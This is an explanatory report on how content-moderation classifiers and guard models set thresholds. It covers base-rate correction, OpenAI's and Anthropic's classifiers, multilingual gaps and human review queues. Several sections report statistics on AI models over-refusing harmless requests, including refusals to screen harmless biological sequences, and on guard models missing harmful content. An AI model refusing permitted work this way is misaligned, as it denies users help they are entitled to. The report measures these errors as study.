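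| Violence | 0.48% | 9.9% |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.1% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.9% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| Any harmful category | 3.4% | about 40% |

After three rounds, the classifier trained with active learning had improved more in every category.

Examples from real traffic were especially useful. When the classifier was trained on about 90,000 public examples, its precision on self-harm, averaged over all thresholds, was 0.063. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples, aimed mainly at errors on hate speech, raised it to 0.086. Adding 60,000 labelled messages from OpenAI's traffic raised it to 0.621.

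Enrichment can also teach a classifier the wrong features. In the training data, 17 of the 21 examples with "all immigrants" were hateful, and the classifier learned to treat the phrase itself as hate. An early version also gave "black women" a high hate score. The team countered this with pairs of sentences that made the same insulting claim, one about a group of people and the other about an object, such as a blanket. Only the sentence about people had the label "hateful", so the classifier had to use both the insult and its target.

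### Why enrichment overstates risk

Suppose a team trains a classifier on data that are 30% harmful, and its scores are calibrated probabilities for such data. In use, only 0.3% of messages are harmful. The scores then overstate the risk, as they do when a bank discards honest payments. The odds of harm are 142 times lower in use than in training (0.003/0.997 against 0.3/0.7), so

true odds = odds according to the score / 142.

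| Score | True probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 5.9% |
| 0.99 | 41% |

In the bell-curve example, a threshold of 0.5 on the uncorrected score puts the boundary at 0.42. The table compares this boundary with two others for 100,000 messages, 300 of them harmful.

| Choice of threshold | Boundary | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
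| 0.5 on the uncorrected score | 0.42 | 215 | about 7,700 |
| Least harm, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm | 1.41 | 103 | about 810 |
| Fewest errors | 2.90 | 9 | 5 |

The uncorrected boundary is far too strict if the goal is to make as few errors as possible. It is also too strict for minimizing harm, unless missing an unsafe message is at least 142 times as bad as flagging a safe one. A service might accept that ratio for messages about suicide, but probably not for mild insults.

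The size of this effect depends on how the team enriches the data. The correction applies when the team selects by label, for example by writing extra harmful messages or by taking equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. Active learning selects messages by their content, before anyone knows the labels. Among messages that look alike, the harmful share is the same as in traffic, so a classifier flexible enough to learn that share everywhere would not overstate the risk. Real classifiers are less flexible, and they are trained on few ordinary messages if the team labels only suspicious ones. The random picks in OpenAI's procedure help by adding ordinary messages.

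It is still common to select training examples by label. For *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Lek, Mălan and colleagues trained a guard model, a classifier that screens a language model's inputs and outputs, on 20,000 safe and 20,000 unsafe examples. Its score estimates the natural logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the text given the label "unsafe" divided by its probability given "safe". They flag texts that score above 0, which assumes that both classes are equally common. If the estimates were exact and 0.3% of traffic were harmful, a threshold of 5.8 would produce the fewest errors. If a miss were also 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a threshold of 1.2 would do the least harm.

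### From labelled examples to written policies

In September 2024, OpenAI replaced its 2022 classifier with a model based on GPT-4o that also accepts images. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes the new model's scores as better calibrated than the old ones. A developer would still need to correct the scores if their users send a larger or smaller share of harmful content than the calibration data contain. OpenAI's data collection has changed less than the model. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists real-world data, active learning, expert labels and synthetic examples.

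OpenAI also moderates its own products with *Safety Reasoner*, a language model that takes a written policy and a message as input and reasons about whether the message breaks the policy. An ordinary classifier has to infer the policy from labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced a public version, explains that staff can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI often launches a product with a strict policy and adjusts it as it learns about the risks. Moderation of a new product can therefore be too strict by choice, whatever the share of harmful examples in the training data.

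Reasoning about every message would take a lot of computation, so in areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers first select the relevant messages for Safety Reasoner to review. Their boundary is cautious enough to miss few of these messages. Suppose the first stage catches 98% of harmful messages and flags 5% of harmless ones, and the second catches 90% of the harmful messages it receives and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Together they would catch 88% of harmful messages and flag 0.1% of harmless ones. The second stage removes most of the false alarms but can't recover harmful messages that the first stage missed.

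OpenAI has found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform the public version of the reasoning model. On a test that required the right answer under several policies at once, the larger public model succeeded on 46% of items and Safety Reasoner on 52%, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

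### Error rates in tests and in ordinary traffic

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked language models whether to flag each of about 1,400 items from seven public tests. Half of the items were harmful. Most of the models are small and from an older generation, but they varied widely in whether they erred toward flagging too much or too little.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
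|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.7% | 24.9% |

Llama and Mistral flagged a message from someone who described coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. OLMo allowed a slur-free demand to keep disabled children out of public schools. OLMo and Gemma sometimes switched between being too strict and too permissive when Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". A general model's boundary therefore depends partly on how the question is worded.

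Hu also tested four dedicated guard models, leaving out items about everyday morality. All four flagged a smaller share of harmless items than the general models' average of 33%. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so some of its misses reflect its narrower policy rather than a badly learned boundary.

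So guard models don't all end up strict, even though their developers train them on enriched data. But much of the effect of enrichment is hard to see in a test where half the items are harmful. In traffic that is 0.3% harmful, even a 10% false alarm rate produces more than 30 false alarms for every harmful message.

Hu calculates that OLMo is the best of the open models when at most 5% of content is harmful and both errors are equally bad. At 1% harmful, however, OLMo would make about 10 errors per 100 items, while flagging nothing would make only one. Qwen2.5 32B becomes better than flagging nothing once a miss is about 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and by then it is also better than OLMo. At the thresholds in the table, OLMo is never the best of these three options, however the two errors are weighted.

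All six open models were also overconfident. Hu corrected this by dividing each model's log-odds by a constant, which reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any decision. The corrected scores are calibrated for data that are half harmful. If 0.3% of the data were harmful, a score of 0.9 would correspond to a 2.6% probability of harm.

Lek and colleagues' guard model had a calibration error of 0.088, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, a widely used alternative. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that paraphrasing a response changed guard models' scores, especially for smaller models. Training the models to score paraphrases consistently also improved their calibration.

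False alarms can be much rarer in ordinary traffic than in these tests. Anthropic uses what it calls constitutional classifiers to screen conversations with its Claude models. The first version raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the increase on ordinary traffic was not statistically significant.

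In the newer version, a classifier that needs little compute checks Claude's internal activations in every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic, so at most one message in 2,000 would be refused by mistake.

The gap between 0.05% and the rates in Hu's table doesn't mean that Anthropic's classifiers are hundreds of times better. Public tests often include harmless messages chosen because they look harmful, while most ordinary messages are far from the boundary. Detecting a few severe dangers is also easier than judging insults and hate speech. And a low refusal rate means that false alarms are rare, but the classifier could still miss harmful messages.

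### Harmless requests that look harmful

A language model can also refuse a request without a separate classifier. Researchers test whether it refuses too often with harmless requests that contain alarming words. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses "shoot" in a question about competitive games and "liquidate" in one about selling a company's assets.

Recent models rarely refuse harmless prompts in the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, a standard collection, and 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder one. Quoting either range as "the" false refusal rate would be misleading, because the rate depends on which requests a service receives. For example, if 1% of a service's harmless requests are as close to the boundary as those in FalseReject, and the model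 refuses 30% of them and none of the others, its false refusal rate is 0.3%.

How to fix a refusal depends on which part of the system produced it. On another set of difficult prompts, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% before Claude Opus 5 could answer, and the model refused a further 6.2%. Retraining the model would therefore have left almost three quarters of these refusals in place.

Specialists may get far more refusals than other users. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested language models on screening 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless.

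| Model | Harmless sequences it declined to screen | Toxin stand-ins it declined to screen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 of 100 | 57 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Opus distinguished the two groups better than Sonnet did. But the task was itself a safety check, so refusing to screen a toxin was also unhelpful.

Researchers can locate a model's refusal boundary by varying how harmful a request is. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, graded from clearly safe educational questions at level 1 to clearly harmful requests at level 5. A refusal at level 1 or 2 is a false alarm, and an answer at level 5 is a miss. At level 3, the right decision depends on the policy. Each model also predicts whether it would refuse a request, then receives the same request in a new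 conversation to check the prediction.

Matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests locate the boundary more precisely. In *Safety for Whom?*, both requests in a pair concern the same event or institution, but one asks for a factual explanation and the other for propaganda. A model that reacts only to the topic would treat both alike. Training on such pairs sharply reduced refusals of the harmless requests while refusals of the harmful ones stayed high, which suggests that the model got better at telling them apart.

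The wording of training answers also affects how strict a model is. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that models answered more of the harmless requests that looked harmful when their training answers explained the problem with a harmful request but left out the usual statement of refusal.

Measurements of how strict or permissive a system is can soon be out of date. *RAW* (2026), a study of real conversation logs, found that the overall refusal rate tripled during the period the logs covered.

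### Where misses dominate

Only about 5% of the training data for OpenAI's 2022 classifier was in languages other than English, and Markov and colleagues had not yet tested those languages rigorously. The 2024 model did better in 98% of the 40 languages that OpenAI tested, with some of the largest gains in Telugu and Bengali.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a guard model for many languages, reports that adding harmful training examples turned an overly permissive classifier into an overly strict one. A classifier trained only on English missed far more harmful requests in translation than in English. The developers then added translations of the harmful examples but not of the harmless ones. The new classifier learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of harm, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. The developers fixed this by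 balancing harmful and harmless examples within each language.

Its successor, *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), was tested on 29,053 responses in 17 languages, 16.6% of them harmful. Improvements for other languages reduced misses from 1,531 to 360, or about 7.5% of harmful responses, and false alarms from 1,999 to 1,482, or about 6% of harmless ones. False alarms still outnumbered misses four to one because most responses were harmless. The guard was much more permissive in Hindi, where it missed 22.2% of harmful responses, than in English, where it missed 4.6%.

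Translation can't fill every gap in safety data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that guard models covering 17 and 119 languages rely substantially on machine translations of English safety data, but insults and threats that depend on local culture may have no English original. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined 21 resources for Hausa, Swahili and French and found no examples of self-harm or sexual content originally written in Hausa or Swahili. A team working in either language would have to collect its own native text to measure its miss rate for these categories.

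Other evidence suggests that the gap between languages is often small and sometimes reversed. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that language models' safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, though results differed by type of harm. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages, and 22 of them had weaker safeguards in English than in languages with little training data. These studies measured how models respond, not how guard models classify, so they don't contradict the results for Hindi.

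A model can also be both too permissive and too strict in the same language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that ambiguous cases near the boundary contributed both to models answering requests they should have refused and to models refusing harmless ones. Lowering the threshold for refusal in such a language would reduce misses but increase false refusals.

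Performance also varies between categories. OpenAI's 2024 model has an average precision of 0.950 for sexual content, 0.790 for hate, 0.711 for hateful threats and 0.637 for threatening harassment. In the 2022 traffic sample, sexual content was the most common harmful category and hateful threats were the rarest. Rarity doesn't fully explain the differences, because self-harm was rarer than hate but has a higher average precision, 0.841. Average precision also depends on how common each category is in the test data, which may account for some of the differences.

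Quality checks can also overlook harmful messages that were labelled harmless in rare categories. When OpenAI audited its labels in 2022, the rate of agreement between labellers and auditors was uninformative because nearly everything was harmless. For each category, the auditors instead checked ten examples that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. This procedure finds many errors with little work, but it can't find a harmful message that the labeller marked as harmless and the classifier scored at 50% or below. Labellers are also more likely to miss harmful messages when a category is rare.

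### A threshold for each category

A single threshold for all categories would treat very different risks alike. Suppose a team trains one classifier for sexual content and another for hateful threats, each on data that are half harmful, and uses both on traffic like OpenAI's in 2022. If both are calibrated on their training data, a score of 0.9 on this traffic means a 12% probability of sexual content but only a 0.3% probability of a hateful threat. Missing a threat may also be much worse than missing an explicit joke.

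OpenAI's moderation model gives a separate score for each category. In its current guide, OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as input to their own policies, for example to send a message to human review, and not as an automatic decision to block it. OpenAI also warns that policies based on these scores may need recalibration when it updates the model.

In *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022), Son, Baek and colleagues explain how platforms combine such scores. A platform for children might remove an image if it shows a child together with a weapon or violence. The detectors for children, weapons and violence each need a threshold, and the best value for one depends on the others. The paper's method searches for the thresholds that catch the most harmful content while keeping precision above a chosen level, such as that of human moderators.

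Classifiers and human moderators can divide the work in two ways. For posts that users have reported, the classifier can remove the clearest violations and leave the rest to moderators, so its mistakes are harmless posts that it removes. For new posts, which are too numerous for people to read, the classifier can approve the clearly harmless ones and send the others to moderators, so its mistakes are harmful posts that it approves.

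Requiring high precision affects reported posts and new posts very differently. In the bell-curve example, suppose 90% of automatic removals must be correct. If half of the reported posts are harmful, the classifier can remove 73% of the harmful ones. If 0.3% of all new posts are harmful, it can remove only about 0.3% of the harmful ones. A platform that requires precise automatic removal will therefore be very permissive towards new posts unless people review many of them.

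### How human review limits the threshold

Sending uncertain cases to people helps most when the classifier has low confidence in the decisions it gets wrong. Hu calculated the error rate on the remaining items if people review the half on which a model is least confident. For Qwen2.5 32B, it fell from 13.6% to 4.4%. For OLMo, it was still 24.7%, because OLMo was confident in many of its misses. Better calibration wouldn't help, since it doesn't change which items are the least certain.

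Few platforms could review half of their content. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook used to test thresholds for different markets and review queues. Lowering a threshold sends more posts to reviewers, and the simulator estimates how much longer posts would wait. In one example, a change in staffing raised the share of time that reviewers were busy from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average wait from 189 to 1,343 seconds. When reviewers are this busy, even a slightly stricter threshold could cause long delays, and people would see harmful posts in the meantime.

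The limit also affects which posts reviewers see first. Facebook's system could prioritize posts predicted to spread widely or contain severe violations. A harmful post with few expected views might then wait a long time, even if its score was above the threshold, so the boundary users experience depends on the queue as well as the classifier.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a platform is too permissive or too strict. In late 2020, Facebook estimated that 0.10% to 0.11% of content views were of hate speech and said that, of the hate speech it acted on, it found about 95% before users reported it. Neither figure shows what share of hate speech Facebook missed, because the first depends on how widely posts spread and the second leaves out hate speech that nobody found.

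The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2024) that this requirement should be read as covering precision and the share of harmful content caught, not plain accuracy. Measuring the share caught requires reviewing many posts, because random samples contain few harmful ones.

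Wei and colleagues show that a platform can reduce this cost by grouping posts by classifier score, labelling a larger share of some groups than others, and weighting the results to represent all posts. They also recommend against reporting only a summary metric such as the F1 score, which can be the same for a platform that removes too much and one that removes too little.
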